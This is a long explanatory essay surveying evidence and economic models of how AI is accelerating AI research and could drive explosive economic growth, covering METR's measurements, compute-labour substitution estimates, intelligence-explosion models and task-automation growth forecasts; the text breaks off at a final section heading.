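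Duplication becomes a serious limit only after AI has taken over most of the other tasks. Suppose a laboratory runs a thousand AI copies for each person it had before, each copy works as fast as that person, and AI can do 90% of the work. The laboratory is then 9.3 times as fast as before if λ is 0.7 and 9.9 times as fast if λ is 1. If AI can do 99% of the work, the figures are 56 and 91.

### How much AI speeds up engineers

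METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

That result is now out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) reports that newer models do speed developers up, but it could not measure by how much. It says many developers refused to join a second trial because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. The trial probably understated the speed-up, because the developers who expected the largest gains were the most likely to refuse.

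Surveys give larger numbers. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast but increasing the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. Participants estimated an increase in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The gap between speed and value is what we would expect from Amdahl's law, since people may notice how fast a task goes and overlook the tasks that still take as long as before. But the developers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI helped them. When Anthropic cited a staff survey as evidence about its own research, METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were crude and people answer such questions inaccurately.

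Kwa instead used the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors added per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. If they used to spend half their time coding and other tasks went no faster, their research output rose about 2.8-fold at σ = 1. The estimate hardly changes for values of σ from 0.5 to 2, because a lower σ implies that coding became much faster but also less valuable. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with important code, and to between about 1.8 and 2.1 if AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same purpose.

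### How much faster whole laboratories have become

When a laboratory's staff work faster, its research speeds up by less than their work does, partly because experiments also need computing power. In a document from August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document.

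METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

- Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with 1.3 or 3 times also possible.
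- Its benchmark index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, or 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.
- AI probably caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and faster growth in training compute did not cause it.
- AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears most directly on the serial fraction, but Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks. The result surprised some specialists. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

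By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, although AI had automated parts of it. The news site Decrypt reported the same month that AI was writing most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and Google's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate.

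On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). This need not contradict the October report. If improvements get harder to find, AI can do a growing share of the research and be responsible for much of the progress while the pace stays the same. The pace may also have changed since that report.

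### What these figures reveal about the serial fraction

Google's 88% is a share of code changes, not of time. Suppose 100 changes used to take ten hours of human time each, and 12 of them now need none. If each of the other 88 needs one hour of steering, human time falls from 1,000 hours to 88 and the work goes 11 times as fast. If each needs eight hours, the work goes only 1.4 times as fast.

A measured speed-up S means that the serial fraction, 1 − p, is at most 1/S, because S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). If AI has doubled a laboratory's pace, at most half of the original work can be serial. If AI caused only 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, the limit is about 56%. But the same doubling is compatible with very different futures, as the next table shows.

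| Share of work sped up | Speed-up of that share | Overall speed-up | Share of time now spent on the rest | Further gain possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Unlimited | 2 | 100% | None |
| 60% | 6 times | 2 | 80% | 1.25 times |
| 90% | 2.25 times | 2 | 20% | 5 times |
| 100% | 2 times | 2 | 0% | No ceiling |

These calculations assume that tasks stay in fixed proportions, which Anthropic's code figures contradict. If half the original work was coding and the proportions never changed, even infinitely fast coding could only have doubled the amount of code, because the other half of the work would have taken as long as before. Contributors produced eight times as much, or more than four times as much after Kwa's adjustment for wordiness, so they must be using more code for each piece of research, as Gustafson would expect. Kwa concludes that σ between coding and other research tasks is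 at least 0.5, but it could be lower if much of the extra code is nearly useless.

Records of how staff spend their time would help most. If researchers now spend 20% of their time on tasks that AI does not speed up, Amdahl's law allows at most another fivefold gain unless AI learns those tasks. The same records would help estimate σ. In Kwa's model, researchers who used to spend half their time coding would now still spend half if σ is 1, but only 17% if σ is 0.5.

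## Models of AI research with compute and labour as inputs

When AI speeds up a laboratory's AI research, the better AI that results may speed up the research further. Some researchers think this loop could cause a software-only intelligence explosion, meaning runaway improvement in AI algorithms with the stock of chips held fixed. The main objection is that testing new ideas requires chips. Much of the debate therefore depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research compute (the computing power a laboratory uses for experiments) and the mental work of designing, coding and interpreting those experiments.

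### The equation for algorithmic progress

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the equation

Ȧ = θA^φ F(K, L)^λ

- A is the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, a laboratory can do the same work with half the computing power. Ȧ is the speed at which A rises.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- φ is the effect of past progress on new progress. With a constant research effort, growth in A slows down if φ is below 1, because ideas get harder to find, and speeds up if φ is above 1.
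- K is research compute, and L is mental work by people or AI.
- F is a CES function that combines K and L into research effort.
- λ is the parallelisation exponent from Charles Jones's growth model, which allows for duplicated work.

Now suppose that AI learns to do everything a human researcher does. If each copy needs c units of computing power at A = 1, and the laboratory sets aside an amount K_inf to run copies, then

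L = H + AK_inf/c

where H is the number of human researchers. Better algorithms therefore let the laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the algorithms further.

### Three cases for σ

Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, θA^(φ−1)F^λ. An explosion requires this rate to keep rising as A rises. Once AI does most of the work, L grows in proportion to A, so whether an explosion occurs depends on how F responds to L. In the CES function, γ is the weight on compute. The last column of the table uses φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5.

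| σ | Research effort F, once AI labour is plentiful | Condition for an explosion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Grows in proportion to A | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, explosion |
| Exactly 1 | Grows in proportion to A^(1−γ) | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.85, no explosion |
| Below 1 | Approaches a ceiling | φ > 1 | 0.5, no explosion |

The ceiling in the third case is γ^(−σ/(1−σ)) × K, the same kind of limit as for the table workshop with unlimited labour. If σ is 0.5 and the laboratory starts with K and L both equal to 1, research effort can at most double. Ideas keep getting harder to find after that, but research effort can no longer grow to compensate. With φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.7, growth falls to about a sixth of its starting rate by the time the algorithms are 100 times better.

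Progress could escape this limit only if φ were above 1. But then a fixed number of human researchers with a fixed number of chips would already produce accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

In the middle case, where σ is 1, an explosion can fail even without a ceiling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts compute's share at about two thirds. AI labour then has only a third of the effect it would have if it could replace compute freely, which by the paper's estimates is too little for an explosion.

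### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A laboratory that minimises its costs will choose compute and staff so that

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where w is pay and r is the price of compute. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to pay, the laboratory uses σ% more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

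They then replaced K with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest training runs. The estimate fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value that implies fixed proportions.

Both results can come from the same records. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory triples its staff over several years and uses 300 times as much research compute, while compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay. Compute per employee rises 100-fold in response to a tenfold fall in relative price, which gives a σ of 2. But if the laboratory's largest training runs also grow 300-fold, an experiment of that size costs 30 times as much relative to pay as one at the old maximum size did. The laboratory runs a third as many of these largest experiments per employee as before, which gives a σ of about 0.3.

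The choice therefore depends on whether research needs large experiments. Adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. This counts against the first result, but the second rests on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they used a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second regression, which partly explains why it fits almost perfectly.

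The one-third figure may be far off. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu also had to count all staff as researchers, fill in missing pay data from sources such as job postings, and guess which chips each firm used.

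Their first estimate is also sensitive to the data and method used. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different method of calculating compute prices. A σ of 0.89 is below the threshold for an endless explosion. But if compute and labour have equal weights, it still allows research effort to rise about 300-fold, so in practice the size of that limit matters more than which side of the threshold σ is on.

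An experiment would be more informative than further regressions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Could researchers work around a shortage of chips?

The research group Epoch AI argued that a software explosion would probably stall early, citing an estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If that value applied to AI research and both inputs had equal weights, progress could never exceed about six times today's pace. In his note for Forethought, Tom Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher limit.

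Manufacturing data show what happens when a firm hires more workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. When eight AI researchers were asked to imagine that everyone in their field became as good as its best people, their median guess was that progress would become six times as fast.

Davidson also thinks a ceiling of six is implausible in itself, because unlimited superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and improve every part of the training process. He doubts that the ceiling is below 10 and leans towards more than 30, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. This is an informed guess, and he accepts that a sceptic could reasonably believe in a low ceiling.

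His most interesting argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips, so the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips does not. Sceptics reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that better algorithms do not let the laboratory run more of these, because it uses the same improvement to make its largest runs more powerful.

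Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn what they need from much smaller experiments. He adds that training runs have for ten years grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so large experiments have become scarcer, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

That history is less reassuring if growth in training runs was a source of progress. Hans Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the algorithmic gains from 2012 to 2023 to changes that help more at larger scales. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that only about 2.6-fold of the 6,930-fold total gain in the Gundlach study was independent of scale. With a fixed stock of chips, laboratories could no longer get such gains by training larger models. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because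 they expected to build them. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for other kinds.

Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of a very large explosion despite compute bottlenecks, meaning at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year with no new hardware. He expects compute to matter little until AI labour has grown enormously, but this depends on what counts as little. With equal weights on compute and labour, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research 32-fold if σ is 1 and 10-fold if σ is 0.83. For a 100,000-fold increase, the speed-ups are 316-fold and 20-fold.

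### Feedback loops and growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI research as a diagram of arrows rather than choosing a production function. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and progress accelerates by itself when the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

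Suppose 1% better algorithms make AI 2% more capable, and 1% more capable AI speeds up algorithmic research by 0.3%. This loop has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If earlier discoveries also help later ones with an elasticity of 0.2, the total is 0.8, and progress slows down because this is below 1. If the 0.3 rises to 0.5, the total becomes 1.2 and progress accelerates. A shortage of compute, data or human judgement would lower one of these elasticities.

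An acceleration can therefore begin and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes and AI can improve only the second. If their computing costs add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each process:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If each process initially accounts for half the total cost, a tenfold improvement in the second makes the whole only 1.8 times as efficient. The first process then accounts for 91% of the cost, and even a perfect second process would only double the original efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It follows the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, and it ends unless AI also learns to improve the first process.

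A spurt can also end because a process nears its natural limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. Davidson argued that it is enough for one route to better AI to avoid the compute bottleneck, but that route must also have enough room for improvement.

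To see whether the loop is already strong enough, they multiplied three numbers:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they put the return to research at ln 3/ln 3, or 1.
2. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises it by about 0.065 points, which in their units is an elasticity of 6.5.
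3. The third number is the unknown one, the increase in research productivity from one more ECI point.

The product exceeds 1 if an extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. The estimate of the actual gain comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive with AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefits of AI for engineers were still unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop was too weak to sustain itself.

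The 9% average is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If productivity only doubled, the average is about 4%. But the average may also understate recent gains. If productivity rose fourfold overall but only by 50% over the first eight points, each of the next eight points raised it by about 13%.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7%, below their estimate of the actual return. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes, the threshold is higher. The calibration therefore shows which numbers matter, but not reliably whether the laboratories'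 actual return is above the threshold.

### More tasks or more AI workers

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that most models combine. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with each unit of compute. The tasks are complements, meaning the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is below 1. An explosion is still possible if both kinds of progress are fast enough.

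If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. When AI can do a share α of the tasks and L researchers concentrate on the rest, research output cannot exceed

L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, research output is limited to 100 times what the researchers could produce alone when AI can do 90% of the tasks, and 10,000 times when it can do 99%. The limit keeps rising as long as the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking.

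If AI learns to do more research tasks but nothing else improves, a laboratory runs short of AI workers. Suppose it has 100 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 300 more. Its output cannot exceed the work of 400 people, however many tasks AI learns, because all those tasks share the same chips.

Tadepalli calculated a rate of return for each, which must be above 1 for an explosion:

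| | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

The efficiency figure is the growth rate of AI efficiency divided by that of research staff. For capability, Tadepalli used METR's estimates of the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli inferred from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli also attributed a little under half of the doublings to better software rather than more compute. The tests may be a poor guide to the messier parts of research, so the capability return could be too high.

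Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs across their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations, which is the more robust result. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs would.

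Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, the input that Whitfill and Wu hold fixed, so it does not contradict their finding that a σ below 1 prevents an explosion unless φ is above 1. Tadepalli's results concern whether human work will limit AI research. A laboratory that meets both conditions could still run out of chips for experiments.

### How quickly the loop can turn

All these equations treat feedback as continuous, but a laboratory has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help to build the next. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows how much it matters.

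In the standard equations, growth that keeps accelerating usually reaches infinity at a definite date. Nobody expects this to happen literally, but it suggests an enormous rise within a short period. Ord proves that if progress comes in rounds, it can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time. If each round takes at least some minimum time, this can't happen, however large the improvement per round.

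For example, suppose each round doubles the speed of research, so that the first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many rounds would fit into four years. But if no round can take less than three months, growth settles at four doublings a year, a 16-fold annual increase. Growth can keep accelerating only if each round also brings a larger proportional improvement than the last. Ord considers this kind of acceleration, in which growth never becomes infinite, to be the default.

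Time therefore limits the process even if AI labour can easily replace compute. A laboratory can shorten a training run by using more chips, but in a software-only explosion the number of chips is fixed. Smaller changes, such as better tools around an existing model, take less time and could continue between training runs.

### Can better judgement replace compute?

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks. Models and human experts proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while one AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 chip. If the best human attempt at a task needed 20 hours to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model had a compute multiplier of 2.

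The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

In the equation for algorithmic progress, this skill multiplies K. Doubling the multiplier doubles the ceiling even if σ is zero, so the ceiling rises as judgement improves, even with a fixed supply of chips. But judgement has limits, because even a perfect researcher has to run the experiments whose results nobody can predict. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models predict results. The best model had closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the lowest possible error. If the trend continues, models would close 90% of the gap in 2030.

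Other results from TasteVal are less favourable to an explosion. The quality of the models' final solutions has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models have become much faster at reaching a good result, but their best results have improved more slowly. None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. The human experts' solutions didn't either, so the tasks may not have called for one.

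The tasks also made judgement easier than it is in a laboratory, because researchers could check their progress against a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether models choose worthwhile problems. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing this in *TASTE*, where they asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

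Better judgement can also use up some of the compute it saves. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it needed about 28% less experimental compute, though the difference could be due to chance. The whole run cost 53% more. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have to divert some of them from other work to do the extra thinking.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

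In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published data on the perplexity of its models before the later stages of training (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that perplexity had fallen by about 2% a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 14% a year since (declines of 0.022 and 0.156 a year in its logarithm).

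This could mean that AI has begun to speed up pretraining research, but there is a simpler explanation. A forum user, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The change came at about the time of a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. If gw is right, researchers had accumulated good ideas that needed larger training runs to work. The bottleneck would then have been large-scale training, and relieving it would have released several years' gains at once, in a burst that would end when those ideas ran out.

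Perplexity also covers only part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Broader indices of ability, including the ECI, do not show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesised in December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

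OpenAI would need to publish how much compute it used to train each model for outsiders to tell whether better research is replacing compute. If perplexity has fallen quickly even between models trained with the same compute, better algorithms or data are responsible. Showing that AI produced those improvements would also require records of whether people or AI came up with them.

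## Models of growth across the whole economy

Faster AI research alone would not get houses or power stations built. To estimate how much AI could raise growth across the economy, economists model production as a set of tasks, some done by machines and others by people. The same paper contains both the lowest forecast, growth of 2.5% a year in 2075, and the highest, infinite income around 2060.

### Growth as machines take over tasks

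In 2017, Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, combined automation with Baumol's cost disease. In their model, output requires many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is below 1. Machines do a share β of the tasks. If K machines and L workers spread themselves evenly over their tasks, then

Y = A[β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where A is the general level of technology and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, as in the CES formula.

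When machines take over more tasks, each task gets fewer machines, while workers can concentrate on the tasks that remain. This concentration has the same effect as multiplying every worker's productivity by (1 − β)^(−1/(1 − σ)). Suppose σ is 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. This factor then grows by about 2% a year, and in the long run the economy can grow at the same rate, even if machines never improve. After two centuries people would do only 13% of the tasks.

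In a simulation of this kind by Aghion and colleagues, machines end up doing almost everything but account for only about a third of all income, because the few tasks left to people are scarce and so stay expensive.

This kind of growth falls to zero if automation stops and nothing else improves. It can speed up if machines also get better as they take over more tasks.

Explosive growth has stricter conditions. It cannot happen if σ is below 1 and people must always do even 1% of the tasks. If machines do everything needed to make goods, workers no longer limit output, and the growth rate keeps rising as technology improves. If machines do all the research and earlier discoveries help later ones (φ above 0), income in the equations reaches infinity at a definite date.

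Partial automation can be enough if σ is exactly 1. Let machines do a share a of the tasks in making goods and a share b of those in research. If 1% better technology raises output by 1%, growth explodes when

b/((1 − a)(1 − φ)) > 1

Jones and Tonetti set φ at −2, which means ideas get much harder to find. Even then, automating slightly more than three quarters of both kinds of task would be enough.

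Aghion and colleagues also described limits on growth that might remain after full automation. Computers in 2016 did more than 100 billion times as many operations per second as in 1943, but thermodynamics limits the efficiency of power stations. A superintelligence could not change the laws of physics, so growth might come to depend on essential tasks that are hard to improve.

### Linking automation to computing power

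Aghion and colleagues assumed a pace of automation. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, the pace instead depends on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. AI can do more tasks as developers train it with more effective compute. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe a feedback loop in which better AI automates more work. This attracts more investment and speeds up the design of better chips, both of which lead to better AI.

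Davidson weighted each cognitive task by what people earned from it in 2020. He predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of this work to 100% in about three years and become significantly superhuman within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*.

The economy would change more slowly than this suggests. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calculated that unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed the same. The formula for one unlimited input gives the same answer if cognitive work earns half of all income and σ is 0.67. GDP can rise further only when people or machines build more capital or improve technology. Davidson's GDP forecasts leave out several possible delays, such as regulation.

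Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a similar model, which treats AI systems as "digital workers". If a data centre has 1,000 units of computing power and AI needs 10 units to do as much of a task as one person, the data centre can supply 100 digital workers for that task. AI can do a task once training runs are large enough. A somewhat smaller AI model can also do it by using more computing power each time, up to a limit.

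Epoch AI set the elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1 between labour tasks but at 1 between labour as a whole and capital. The tasks that people still do therefore limit growth, but a shortage of machines and buildings never caps output. If labour earns 60% of income and AI can do every labour task, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise output 63-fold with capital fixed. In Davidson's model, a shortage of capital would stop the rise much earlier.

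In GATE, workers by default move at once to tasks that AI cannot do. Epoch AI also included a case in which workers never change tasks. If σ is 0.3 and AI does unlimited amounts of 90% of the labour tasks, total labour rises 27-fold if workers can move but only 2.7-fold if they cannot.

The model also assumes that a single planner chooses investment for the whole economy and, by default, knows what AI will be able to do. It includes the extra cost of building chip factories and other capital quickly. Users can add uncertainty about AI, which would probably reduce investment, or assume that investors ignore how their research benefits others. Both are true of real investors, so the default settings probably make growth too fast. On the other hand, the model leaves out all technological progress unrelated to AI.

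### What automation contributed after 1950

Jones and Tonetti start from history, with a model in which either a person or a machine can do each task and firms use whichever costs less. They call the tasks "weak links" because the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is well below 1.

At the moment a firm switches a task from a worker to a machine, the two cost the same, so the switch alone saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine improves faster than the worker. Suppose sorting a thousand parcels costs $10 whether a worker or a machine does it. If the machine becomes 3.6% more productive each year and the worker does not, the machine's cost falls to about $4.90 in twenty years.

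For American private business from 1950 to 2023, they split the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) as follows:

TFP growth = other progress + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

Machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs. Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had improved at the same pace but taken over no new tasks after 1950. With σ at 0.3, the tasks already automated would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42%. Further improvements to machines would then have had hardly any effect on the economy. TFP growth would have been 87% lower.

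The result depends heavily on how much automation took place. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate the share done by machines in each decade. For private business, the estimated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation was actually half as fast, they can show only that machines improved at least 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, and they give no figure for the lost growth.

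The share of growth lost without new automation also depends on σ, rising from 57% at σ = 0.1 to 134% at σ = 0.5. A loss above 100% would mean that productivity fell. Balsinde (2026) put automation's contribution to growth at around half in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a seminar the two economists gave in February. The evidence that new automation mattered is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

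### Why they chose a low σ

Jones and Tonetti took σ = 0.3 from Sebastian Gechert and colleagues' 2022 meta-analysis of estimates for capital and labour. The published estimates averaged about 0.9, but Gechert and colleagues reached 0.3 after correcting for publication bias and for methods they considered unsound.

Jones and Tonetti cite newer, higher estimates of 0.4 to 0.7, but they treat all such estimates as upper bounds on σ between tasks. This supports choosing a value below the newer estimates, but it does not show how far below.

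The other evidence is the fall in computers' share of income from about 4.3% to 3.0%. This fits a σ below 1, but the fall was surprisingly small. If σ were 0.3 and computers had kept doing the same tasks, a tenfold increase in computing relative to output would have cut the share to 0.02%. Computing became cheaper by much more than a factor of ten, so businesses must have kept finding new tasks for computers, which offset most of the predicted fall.

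### How much unlimited software would add

Jones's estimate that unlimited software would make the economy only about 2% richer covers only tasks that software already does. An economy with unlimited software would also use it for work that people do now, such as bookkeeping or driving. According to Jones and Tonetti's history, moving machines to new tasks was the main source of growth. The 2% is therefore a good estimate of the gain if existing programs became free, but a poor forecast of the effect of AI that can write any program.

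Jones and Tonetti made the same calculation for cognitive work, which they assumed earns a third of GDP. Unlimited cognitive work would raise output by about 19% at σ = 0.3, by 50% at σ = 0.5, and 3.4-fold at σ = 0.75.

### Two simulations of the future

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to their model, which also consists of tasks that machines can take over. Automation raises output, some of which pays for research, and research improves machines, so they take over more tasks. In one simulation, machines keep improving as they have in private business since 1950. In the other, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry. The table shows the results of their March 2026 version.

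| | History continues | Every sector resembles computing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback loop | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Eventual result | Growth approaches 19% very slowly | Infinite income around 2060 |

A loop strength of 0.95 means that 1% more output pays for research that eventually raises output by another 0.95%. Growth can explode if loop strength is above 1. The last two rows apply when people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If 3% of tasks always require people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year in both simulations.

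If past trends continue, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. Whether machines eventually do all tasks or only 97% of them makes no visible difference for about 75 years, so during that time no one could tell from growth statistics which outcome the economy was heading for.

These numbers are not final. In slides from May, Jones gave growth of 13% in 2040 for the faster simulation. The blog Bayesian Investor reports the same figure together with σ = 0.2. A lower σ should slow growth, so Jones and Tonetti had presumably revised other estimates as well.

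Both simulations hold research at a fixed share and investment at 20% of GDP, so neither allows for an investment boom. If AI made new factories and data centres much more profitable, people would probably invest more, as they do in GATE.

### Robots that build more robots

The pace of investment matters even more in models of an industrial explosion, where robots and factories make more robots and factories. Normally, each additional machine adds less to output than the last because there are too few workers to run it. If robots can do all the work, this problem disappears, and capital grows at the rate

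share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

In Jones and Tonetti's starting economy this is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If robots kept output per unit of capital at 0.4 and owners invested half of all output, the economy would grow 15% a year and double in about five years.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described a faster process in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). At first, AI would direct human workers and might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. The number of fully automated factories would then double about once a year. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

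Yearly doubling would require each unit of capital to produce about 2.1 units of output a year, five times as much as now, if owners invested half of all output. Much of today's capital consists of houses and roads, which robots would not need to copy, so this is more plausible than it sounds. But robots also need chips, motors, metals and electricity. If these must be used in fixed proportions and chip factories take three years to double, the whole system settles at 26% growth a year, even if everything else could double in one year.

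### The case against slow forecasts

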